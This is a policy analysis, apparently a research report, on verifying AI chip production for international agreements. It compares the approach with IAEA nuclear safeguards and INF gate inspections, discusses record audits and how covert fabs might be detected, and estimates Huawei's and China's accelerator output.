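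Measurement error is 0.2% at enrichment plants, compared with 5% or 6% for an outsider estimating the supply and use of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With a 0.2% error on the 2026 HBM supply, chip inspectors could reliably detect a gap of about 82,000 accelerators, and exact records would let them detect smaller gaps.

Chip inspectors would probably also need less precision. A 6,000-tonne enrichment plant produces about 570 significant quantities a year, so one significant quantity is less than 0.2% of its output. The 100,000 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example are about 0.8% of the accelerators that 2026's HBM could supply. However, the significant quantity is based on how much material a bomb requires, and nobody has an equivalent figure for AI chips. If better algorithms reduced the number of chips that a dangerous system needs, inspectors would have to detect a smaller discrepancy.

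Centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and useful to anyone who wants a bomb, so operators have limited what inspectors can see since the Hexapartite talks. Under safeguards agreements, a state can ask for a *special material balance area* around a sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without seeing what happens inside. The same approach would work for chips. At a fab, inspectors could count wafers entering and leaving the production line without seeing the recipe.

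The Los Alamos researchers also considered sending the IAEA only a daily status signal, from green to red, in place of the measurements. That would protect the operator, but inspectors could not confirm that the instruments had done the checks. The problem would be worse at a chip plant, because a production count needs yields and order sizes, which are themselves secret. Many of the secrets also belong to the plant's customers, who would not be party to an agreement between the plant and the inspectors.

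Inspectors can detect past uranium work by swiping an empty room for particles, even years later. In 2021 the IAEA was still asking Iran to explain particles at undeclared sites, some of which it linked to activities around 2003. AI chip production leaves no comparable residue, because phone chips are made with similar machines and chemicals. Inspectors would have to rely on machine logs, which the operator keeps and could alter. A finished chip does carry evidence of its origin, as TechInsights showed when it found TSMC's dies in Huawei processors, but someone has to obtain the chip first.

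All the nuclear material in an enrichment plant is uranium, and inspectors can express it in kilograms of U-235. A leading-edge fab makes many kinds of chips, so inspectors also need to know what each wafer is for. HBM and packaging plants are closer to enrichment plants because they make a narrower range of products. Even there, the list of products that count as AI chips needs regular revision as new generations come out, whereas the IAEA's definition of highly enriched uranium does not.

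**Time to misuse.** The IAEA plans its inspections partly around *conversion time*, how long it would take to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Finished accelerators need no conversion, so whoever took them could install them in servers within days or weeks. Tested dies and HBM stacks would need about eight weeks of packaging, assembly and testing on a suitable line. By the IAEA's logic, inspectors should check stores of finished accelerators at least monthly, and could check wafers and dies less often. The consequences of a theft would develop more slowly than with uranium, because the chips would have to run for some time to train a model, and someone might notice the data center.

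### What the IAEA precedent supports

The IAEA's record is better evidence that inspectors could count chips than that governments would allow it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, discussing three in detail, and judges whether each is feasible technically, institutionally, politically and within a reasonable time. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

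| IAEA tool | Krawec's version for AI | Feasibility | Use for a chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public reports that analysts check | A public database of model releases, research, company announcements and chip shipments | High | Improves outside estimates |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states report more than they must | Developers volunteer information on computing use, misuse and audits | Medium | Adds figures that the reporting company chooses |
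| Physical Inventory Listing, a full list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all hardware in a data center | Low | Provides a stock for inspectors to check |

The more useful a tool would be for a production count, the lower its rating. An open database would resemble Epoch AI's existing work and have similarly large errors. The inventory list is the only one of the three that inspectors could use for a material balance. Krawec considers it conceptually sound but rates it low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the data.

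That rating may be too pessimistic for factories. Krawec's inventories would come from data centers, which have many owners, whereas a handful of companies own the main factories. The US foundry rule already requires some of these companies to report on certain customers, without any international body. A single government can therefore start collecting production data, although a rival state would have little reason to trust the result. To use such a system to verify a treaty, the United States and China would still have to accept outside inspectors or find another way to check each other's figures.

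IAEA safeguards exist mainly to stop countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and inspections in the nuclear-armed states depend on what those states offer. The agency therefore has limited experience constraining countries that are already ahead, which a chip agreement would have to do. Member states get access to nuclear technology and training in exchange for complying, an arrangement that Krawec suggests studying for AI. Access to foreign chips might be a weak incentive for China, which is building its own supply chain partly to escape foreign controls.

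The IAEA's methods also took a long time to develop, even among cooperative governments. The six countries in the Hexapartite project took more than two years to agree on an approach, and the undeclared-feed gap remained for another two decades. Georges Besse II took 12 years to reach continuous monitoring. By comparison, TSMC's packaging capacity has grown about ninefold in the past three years.

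## Checking a chip maker's declared output on site

Unlike IAEA safeguards, inspections of chip plants exist only as proposals. The most detailed legal text is Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets out how member countries would keep track of newly made chips. The treaty would stop all countries from building AI much smarter than people until this can be done safely, mainly by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

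### Article VI

The treaty would create an agency, the Coalition Technical Body, to follow each new AI chip from the fab until its owner installs it in a declared data center. The agency would monitor the production of logic dies and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly, and afterwards every sale and transfer. If the agency could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the agency could. The agency would also supervise the closure or conversion of any plant it monitored.

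Article VI is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members could normally trade AI chips with one another while the agency tracked them, but any transfer of machines would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave, because chips last only a few years but a fab can keep making new ones. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines.

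The Council could also cap annual production of AI chips. The cap would be high enough to replace old chips and expand modestly, but too low for a country to build a stockpile before leaving the treaty and racing ahead. It would also give manufacturers a stronger motive to cheat, since a plant that had reached its quota could sell more chips only by hiding them.

The article leaves the methods inspectors would use to count chips, and even the definition of an AI chip, to an annex that negotiators would have to write. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of fabs, and the draft treaty is not one of those three.

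Scher and Thiergart propose a register of production plants, a written record of every handover between firms, and fab inspections with cameras, staff interviews and stock audits. They estimate, with little confidence, that countries could set up the inspections in under a year if they had political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add estimates of a plant's maximum output and checks on samples of its chips. Baker is the most specific about cheating and lists countermeasures for each way of hiding output.

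### Checking the plant and its capacity

The company would first hand over floor plans and a list of its main machines, and inspectors would walk through the plant to check them. Baker borrows this step from the IAEA, mainly to find secret rooms. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. This limit is loose, as the calculation for EUV machines showed.

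The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect, and new chip packaging lines could be designed the same way. Packaging companies are building many of these lines, and planning space for inspectors' counters and cameras before a line opens would cost less than stopping it later to install them.

Inspectors would then need an opening stock, which is difficult to establish in a fab because most of the wafers are moving through production. A fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month and takes four months to process each one has about 100,000 wafers on the line, in about 4,000 carriers of 25. Nobody could count them by hand without stopping production. But the fab's transport system tracks each carrier, so inspectors could pick carriers at random from its list and have the system bring them to a window, where a reader would check the number engraved on each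 wafer. If the list were wrong about 40 carriers, checking 289 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

### Comparing wafer, scrap and test records

Companies can falsify any single record, so inspectors would compare records from different people and machines. Baker suggests fitting instruments to the chipmaking machines or their power supply, and checking a fab's purchases of materials.

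Suppose a fab declares that it started 10,500 wafers of an AI chip, scrapped 500 during processing and finished 10,000, each with 60 candidate dies.

| Record | Figure implied by the declaration | Figure in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers used, from the supplier's invoices and the stock count | 10,500 | 10,700 |
| Wafers in the scrap store | 500 | 500 |
| Dies that went through the testers | 600,000 | 612,000 |
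| Working dies shipped, at a 67% yield | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The invoices show 200 extra wafers, and the tester logs show 12,000 extra dies, which is also 200 wafers' worth. About 8,000 of those dies would work. The fab might reply that it used 200 blank wafers to check its machines and that it tested some dies twice. Inspectors could ask to see the 200 wafers and search the tester logs for repeated dies. If the fab had no good explanation, the match between the two figures would be strong evidence of hidden production.

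A more careful cheat would test the hidden wafers elsewhere and buy the blank wafers through another company. This would take help from outside the fab, which inspectors could look for in the wafer supplier's sales records.

### Counting at the gate

The precedent for counting goods as they leave a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of US and Soviet missiles. For 13 years, each side could keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. The inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They did not go inside the trucks or the plant, according to Scher and colleagues.

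The treaty eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. Russia later broke it by developing a new missile after the gate inspections had ended. Baker notes that the United States took about five years from the start of development to accuse Russia.

Chips are much harder to count at a gate because they are so small. The 2,600 wafers needed for 100,000 H100s would weigh about 330 kg and fit in 104 boxes, which a small truck could carry in one load. The dies cut from them would weigh about 150 kg. Inspectors would therefore have to check every box, the waste, and anything that staff carried out.

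By Epoch AI's estimates, TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025 would have filled roughly 380 boxes a day across all its sites, a manageable number. Inspectors could weigh a box to confirm how many wafers it holds, since each wafer weighs about 130 grams, but weight would not distinguish accelerators from phone processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside. Inspectors would have to open a sample of boxes and look at the size and pattern of the dies.

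A gate at a packaging plant would be more useful. An x-ray would probably show the HBM stacks around a large logic die, and a scanner could read each package's serial number. Morgan Stanley's forecast for the B300 in 2026 works out to about 15,000 packages a day. Baker would also check incoming goods, since undeclared machines, dies or memory stacks would have to pass through the same gate.

### Sampling chips

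The gate count relies on labels, so inspectors would also examine some of the chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips partway through production to check for any features the agreement requires, such as a built-in identifier. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors review chip designs and test randomly chosen finished chips against them.

Inspectors could also test samples to check a production count. They could power up a finished package to see whether its internal identifier matches the number on its lid, cut open a chip declared as a network switch to see whether it is really an accelerator, and retest some of the rejects. They would have to choose the samples themselves and keep them in sight until the test, or the plant could substitute others.

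### Sealing and logging shipments

After the count, the plant would close each box with a numbered, tamper-evident seal and log the serial numbers inside. The next plant would check the seal, count the contents and sign for them. Article V of the draft treaty requires members to notify the agency of any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and to wait for its approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, which would remove much of the advantage of falsely reporting working chips as scrap.

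Baker also suggests video surveillance in transit and a minimum holding time, so that a storage site could not always tell inspectors that the chips they had asked to see had just left. If a packaging plant made 15,000 B300s a day and held each for three days, inspectors could choose from about 45,000.

Seals and signatures become harder to maintain as chips pass through more companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers it infeasible to follow every exported chip's full paper trail through distributors and resellers, and proposes that auditors trace a random sample through contracts, shipping manifests and the receiving site's records. A complete record is more realistic between the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant, because there are only a few handovers. The industry also has commercial reasons to keep one. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes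 records that run from the raw wafer to the finished device, with independent audits and digital signatures to prevent substitution.

### What manufacturers would have to reveal

Each of these checks would reveal something that a manufacturer or its customers would prefer to keep secret. The table lists possible ways to reveal less.

| What inspectors need | What it could reveal | Possible limit |
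|---|---|---|
| Floor plans and machine lists | Manufacturing methods and expansion plans | Inspectors read them on site and take no copies |
| Wafers processed for each design | The size of customers' orders | Code numbers instead of names, and monthly totals |
| Yields | The cost and progress of a new process | A secure computer reports only whether the balance closes |
| Test results | Chip performance | Counts of passes and failures only |
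| Sample chips | The design itself | Tests in a closed room at the plant, with only the verdict leaving it |
| Shipping logs | Who is buying, and where they are | Encrypted logs, with inspectors opening entries at random |

Cryptography could help inspectors detect later changes to a fab's records. Each evening, the fab would run its records through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and give inspectors only the string. Months later, the inspectors would choose some days at random, ask for those days' records and compute the strings again. If the fab had changed even one figure, the strings would not match. The fab would need to add random characters to each file before hashing it, or inspectors could work out the figures by trial and error. The method cannot detect a figure that was false from the start.

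A hash would not be enough to compare figures from several companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes computers that both sides have examined and secured, which take in confidential data and release only a short answer. The proposal is aimed at AI training, but it also suits a production count. The fab would enter the number of dies it had shipped, the memory maker the number of stacks, and the packaging plant the number of finished packages. The computer would then report whether the numbers agreed.

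Baker and colleagues consider existing versions of this technology vulnerable to hacking and say that much of what their scheme needs is unbuilt or untested. Adding up components is far simpler than checking an AI training run, so a small, slow processor could probably do it. Such a processor would also be easier for both sides to examine.

### Objections and replies

The main objection is that the access inspectors need is also useful to spies. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the problem can grow over time. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side's politicians then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can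 worsen the problem, because a rival could store today's data and analyse it later with stronger tools.

Daley's argument about monitoring data centers also applies to fabs. A daily count of wafers for each chip design would reveal when an unannounced chip entered production. Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side check what information has left. Daley still considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. A production count is a promising case for this approach because the result is just a number of objects, and the INF inspectors got such a number without entering the plant. But no monitoring design can hide the number itself, from which a rival could learn how much computing power is on its way.

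Even a good system would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. In 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

Cost is a weaker objection. If 20 plants each had 30 resident inspectors, at an illustrative $300,000 a year per inspector, they would cost $180 million a year, about 0.5% of what the world spent on HBM in 2025. Scanners, seals and the companies' own staff time would add to this. Scher and colleagues expect little effect on other products because AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips. That seems optimistic for logic fabs, where most of the boxes leaving the plant would hold phone and computer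 chips but would still have to be checked.

**Disruption** from routine checks should also be modest, since people, who bring in dust, would rarely need to enter the clean rooms. A halt under Article VI would be far more serious. If TSMC can process 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month, a one-month halt of those lines could reduce output by 1.7 million B300s. The article sets no deadline for the agency to approve a restart, and any member of the Executive Council could veto the agency's decisions, so a rival might use a technical dispute to keep a plant closed. A deadline and an independent appeal would reduce that risk.

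**Falsified records** are a greater danger where one company or government controls every stage, because inspectors would then depend on their own instruments and on what people tell them. Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing staff in neutral places and offering asylum to whistleblowers. A hidden production line needs engineers, technicians and drivers, any of whom might report it, but Baker and colleagues caution that the value of such programmes depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

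**Hardware tampering** could defeat the serial numbers if a manufacturer gave two chips the same identifier or built in a way to change it later. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks at every stage from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips. Comparing a scan of a finished chip with its design files is still an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. A production count is less exposed to tampering than schemes that rely on chips to report their own location or activity, because inspectors can also count the physical packages.

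### Who could inspect which plants

Taiwan is the most important place to inspect because TSMC is based there, but it is also the most awkward. China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not join a treaty as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could accept chip inspections in a similar way.

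The precedent does not settle who the inspectors would be. The draft treaty lets the United States and China run their own checks alongside the agency's, but Taiwan is unlikely to admit Chinese officials to its most valuable factories, and China would have little reason to trust an American count. Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral third parties to verify chip manufacturing in general. Such inspectors could work at TSMC's gates and send the same readings to both governments at the same time. Shipping schedules might need to be released after a delay, since they would help anyone planning a blockade.

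**South Korea** could simply sign the treaty, and it already hosts IAEA inspectors. Its concern would be commercial, because SK hynix and Samsung compete with China's CXMT, and a Chinese inspector who learned how they achieve their yields could help CXMT catch up. Counting at the final test and at the factory gate would avoid most of that risk. South Korea would not be on the Executive Council at first, but Scher and colleagues expect countries with particular leverage over AI to join it, and South Korea has such leverage because it makes half or more of the world's HBM.

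The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before. Soviet inspectors worked at the gate of a missile plant in Utah, and the New START treaty later allowed each side 18 inspections a year. In 1998, Congress also passed a law requiring private companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would have to follow some American-made wafers abroad, since TSMC's Arizona fab has sent wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

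**China** would be opening a much smaller industry, but rivals could tell from its yields how well it was overcoming export controls, and it has strong reasons to conceal that. Because its government has authority over every stage of production, foreign inspectors would need to be at the gates permanently with their own instruments. They could stay only as long as China allowed it, and Article VI's power to halt a plant would bind China only while it remained in the treaty. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START during its invasion of Ukraine.

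## Detecting production that was never declared

Inspectors can check only the plants that a government reports and lets them enter. A country that signs an agreement could still build a chip plant without reporting it, and monitors would have to find it. If a country refuses to sign and runs its plants openly, monitors already know where most of them are but have to estimate their output from outside.

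### The argument that a secret fab is infeasible

Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. Leading-edge fabs need EUV machines, which only one company supplies, so Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking the machines could prevent secret production for years. They also estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication. A state would struggle to build modern chip production without these people, and monitors could check where they work. Intelligence agencies could also use satellite images, financial records and human sources. Scher and Thiergart suspect that international rules backed by a whistleblower programme may be enough to expose a secret plant, although they have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings.

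Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion from the size and complexity of the fabs. They argue that nobody today could covertly build a fab that can make frontier AI chips, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to monitoring for new fabs. They think governments could even halt production of new AI chips worldwide, because chip plants are expensive, large and fragile.

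These papers mostly assert that undeclared production would be hard to hide, so each premise behind that claim needs its own check. The premise about lithography machines has the best evidence, because ASML delivers few EUV machines and the deliveries are conspicuous. But it covers only fabs that use EUV, and SMIC makes AI chips without it, by repeated exposure on older machines.

The premise about people is plausible but vague. Grunewald and Phenicie agree that a fab needs many engineers and technicians whose skills come from years of practice, but nobody has published a list of them, and a large country with its own chip industry already employs many. The time needed is better documented. Even experienced memory makers take more than three years to build a new fab. The premise about materials is weaker, since Scher and Thiergart are themselves unsure whether the raw materials are specific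 enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

### How small a secret plant could be

The premise about size is the weakest because it is based on commercial fabs, and a secret fab could be much smaller. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical violator wants 100,000 H100s, which take about 2,600 wafers at a die yield of 67%. A new plant would have a much lower yield. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor would yield only 12% on an 800 mm² die. At 12%, the violator would need about 14,600 wafers, or 1,200 a month for a year. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC had capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, nearly 40 times as many.

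A plant with 3% of SMIC's capacity would be much bigger than 3% of SMIC's size because it would need at least one of every type of machine, and a single breakdown could stop the whole line. The violator would also need packaging and HBM, which would take about 8,000 wafers to make at SK hynix's yields, so it would have to hide several kinds of production or divert parts from declared plants. The complexity of the process is therefore a better argument against a secret fab than the size of commercial fabs.

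A violator using older machines instead of EUV would make worse chips, but a register of EUV machines would miss its plant. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit speed and uses two dies of roughly 400 mm² each. On the same illustrative process, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, or 48 per wafer. Matching 100,000 H100s would take 200,000 Ascend 950s and, if 80% of packages worked, about 10,300 wafers. That is fewer than the inexperienced plant would need for the larger H100-type dies.

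The argument also weakens if less computing power is enough to do harm. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. If so, a task that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. At a yield of 67%, making those chips would take about 290 wafers in the first case and 100 in the second.

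Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs become feasible as violators need fewer wafers. But they expect hidden data centers to become a problem sooner, since a building with 1,000 H100s looks much like any other commercial building, while even a small fab is larger and easier to detect. They would track chipmaking machines as well as chips. A violator who needed only 100 wafers, which fit in four boxes, would probably take them from a declared plant, because that would be much easier than building a covert fab.

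A government worried only about the most capable AI of the day would instead need to watch for larger quantities of chips each year, because developers use efficiency gains from better algorithms to train stronger models. Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI systems might find new ways to make advanced chips, which would bypass the monitored supply chain.

### Signs of a new fab

Monitors outside the country could look for several signs of a new plant.

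| Sign | Where outsiders could see it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images, building permits | A large industrial building, often years before it makes a chip | What the plant will make |
| Machine purchases | Suppliers' shipping and service records | The type of process and a rough upper limit on output | Machines made at home or bought second-hand without a record |
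| Wafers, gases and chemicals | Suppliers' sales records | Whether a line is running, and roughly how hard | Whether the chips are for AI |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, moves by known specialists, whistleblowers | Which process the plant is developing | Staff whom a government assigns quietly |
| Electricity | Grid records, new substations, infrared images | When the plant starts and stops | How it differs from other heavy industry |
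| Water | Supply permits, wastewater discharge | Wet processing on a large scale | The product, or water that the plant recycles |

None of these signs identifies an AI chip plant by itself. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts or more around the clock, but so can a smelter, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that paper mills and chemical plants also have steady loads. A state could also generate a fab's power away from the public grid. The signs are more convincing in combination. If the owner of a new building with a large, steady load has also hired lithography engineers and bought etching machines, the building is almost certainly a fab.

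Electricity use and satellite images work better for confirming that a known fab has shut down than for finding an undeclared one, because monitors already know where to look and what normal operation looks like. Barnett and colleagues would use them to confirm shutdowns.

Machine makers' accounts can reveal a build-up before any chips appear. Epoch AI points to Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond dies directly to wafers. Customers in China brought in roughly 27% of Besi's revenue in the first six months of 2025, but 45% in the last three. That suggests Chinese companies were expanding advanced packaging, but it does not show which plants received the machines or whether they would use them for AI chips. Other suppliers are harder to follow. EV Group, which makes a related type of machine, is private and publishes no accounts. The Chinese firm Naura introduced a bonding machine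 in March 2026, and its sales would not appear in foreign companies' accounts.

Huawei's suppliers are a partial test of how well outsiders notice new plants. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, the US Semiconductor Industry Association identified five fabs tied to the company, including a logic fab for 28 and 40 nm chips and a memory fab. DigiTimes reported in 2025 that state-backed funds own most of these firms and that none publicly links itself to Huawei, but that people in the industry and even factory staff widely said Huawei ran them. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) also investigated the network in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* and described it as a way around US sanctions.

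Outsiders found the plants fairly easily but had to work harder to learn who controlled them. That is mildly encouraging, but the plants had registered names and nobody was hiding them from treaty inspectors. Most of what outsiders know about the plants also concerns older processes. Outsiders also cannot tell from the plants they found how many they missed.

### Estimating China's output from outside

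China has not agreed to any count of its chips, so estimates of its output show how well outsiders can gauge production without inspectors. Most concern Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

An estimate based on fab capacity alone is far too high. SMIC can make 45,000 advanced wafers a month, or 540,000 a year. If all of them carried Ascend 950 dies, at 48 working dies per wafer, SMIC could make about 26 million dies a year, enough for 13 million chips before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis likewise concludes that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Actual output is about a tenth of this limit, because SMIC also makes phone processors and Huawei cannot get enough memory. SemiAnalysis expects capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

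Huawei also used dies that TSMC, not SMIC, had made for it through Sophgo. In early 2025, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei could build about 750,000 Ascend 910C chips from these dies. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* sets out the calculation. Government sources told CSIS that Huawei had more than 2 million of the dies. Each chip uses two, and industry sources said that about 75% survived packaging. SemiAnalysis later put the stock at more than 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder, which by the same method would be enough for about 1.1 million chips.

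For 2026, Epoch AI starts from memory. It asks how many chips each source of memory could support and arrives at 1.5 million Ascends.

| Source of memory | Chip | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled before the US controls or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China by CXMT and the smaller firm XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
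| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

These four figures differ greatly in quality. The largest, which makes up half the total, comes from a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship, not from an independent estimate. Epoch AI considers it plausible because CXMT makes plenty of ordinary low-power memory, which the 950PR uses instead of HBM. A monitor who tracked every HBM stack in China would therefore miss all 750,000 of these chips.

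Epoch AI estimates Huawei's remaining HBM stockpile by subtracting the memory Huawei has used from the memory it obtained. It assumes that Chinese firms had collected 13 million stacks of 16 GB and that 80% went to Huawei, which gives Huawei 166 million GB. It estimates that Huawei had used 122 million GB by the end of 2025, allowing for packages that failed. The remaining 45 million GB or so would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 would have left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000.

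Small errors in the estimate of the starting stock greatly change such a remainder. If the stockpile had held 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, the remaining memory would have been enough for only about 40,000 chips. The smuggling figures are even less reliable. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, treated any amount above the usual level as smuggled HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

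The estimate for Chinese-made HBM depends mainly on wafer starts and yield. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 a year later. It allows five months from wafer to finished chip, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started 5,000 a month until December and then increased the number steadily, it would have started about 111,000 wafers in that period.

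At 500 dies per wafer, 3 GB per die and a yield of 21%, which is in line with press reports about CXMT, those wafers would provide 35 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which is a tenth of CXMT's. Huawei would then get 30 million GB, enough for about 250,000 chips with 96 GB each if 80% of packages work. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. A yield of 30% would raise the number of chips to about 350,000.

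Even 240,000 may be too high for 2026. CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E only near the end of the year, so few of these stacks could have reached finished chips by December. The estimate could still be right if CXMT had been supplying Huawei with the older HBM3 since the start of the year.

### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for China's output can differ by a factor of four for the same company and year.

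| Source | Period | Units | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Advanced AI chips that Huawei could make |
| CSIS | No fixed period | About 750,000 | Ascend 910Cs from the stock of TSMC dies |
| SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips, including those with TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascend chips, including those with foreign parts |
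| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend chips from all sources of memory |
| JP Morgan, in 3DTested | 2026 | 300,000–350,000 | Cambricon chips, counted at the wafer stage |
| Cambricon's target, in Tom's Hardware | 2026 | 500,000 | Cambricon chips |

Foreign parts probably explain most of the gap for 2025. The US officials may have counted only what Chinese fabs could produce, while SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI counted every Ascend that Huawei finished, regardless of who made its dies and memory. A monitor needs the larger figure to know how many chips exist and the smaller one to forecast production after the stocks of foreign parts run out.

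Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the near-perfect agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks. Huawei's own plans aren't an independent check either. People familiar with the plans gave the press projections that included dies already in stock and Huawei's internal assumptions about yield, according to a report carried on the technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society.

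Timing creates further differences. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC. The bank's unit figures count chips on the wafer. For Cambricon, it estimated 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025 and more than ten times as many in 2026. If the bank counts chips when their wafers enter the line, starts are spread evenly over each year, and Cambricon's chips also take eight months, only about 130,000 would be finished during 2026. The rest of that year's starts would be finished in 2027. Cambricon's target of 500,000 would then be nearly four times the number customers could receive in 2026.

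Chip counts also don't reflect differences in performance. By Epoch AI's measure, the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s. The older 910Cs make up 29% of the units but nearly 40% of the computing power, so an error in the estimate of the HBM stockpile affects total computing power proportionally more than the number of units. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, pointed out that according to Huawei's own roadmap, the company's new chip for 2026 would be less powerful than its best chip of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies because SMIC's yields on large ones were poor. So a published roadmap can give outsiders a clue about yields that the fab keeps secret.

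A teardown of the Ascend 910C found HBM from Samsung and SK hynix alongside TSMC's dies, so monitors could regularly buy chips and take them apart to see when Chinese parts replace foreign ones. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei is therefore unlikely to be leaving usable memory idle, which supports estimating its output from the scarcest component.

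The shortage of memory may not last. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by 2028, and Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s a year from Chinese HBM alone. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which at full capacity could exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines, according to Tom's Hardware. If Huawei keeps its name off them, as it reportedly did with its earlier plants, outsiders could know that a fab exists but leave it out of their estimates of Ascend production.

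The total output of all Chinese designers in 2026 is probably around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, if Huawei's share is still 80%. Epoch AI's median puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million, and the extremes of its confidence intervals reach 6%. If the figure for Nvidia is right, 6% would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly 500,000 more than the central estimate for Huawei. That margin is about five times the size of Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical violation of 100,000 H100s.

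## Stocks made earlier and chips lost after the factory

Governments usually want to know how many AI chips each country or company has, and even an exact count of the chips that factories make in 2027 would not show this. A production count measures only the chips added in a given period. The stock also includes chips made before counting began, and it shrinks as chips fail or their owners destroy them.

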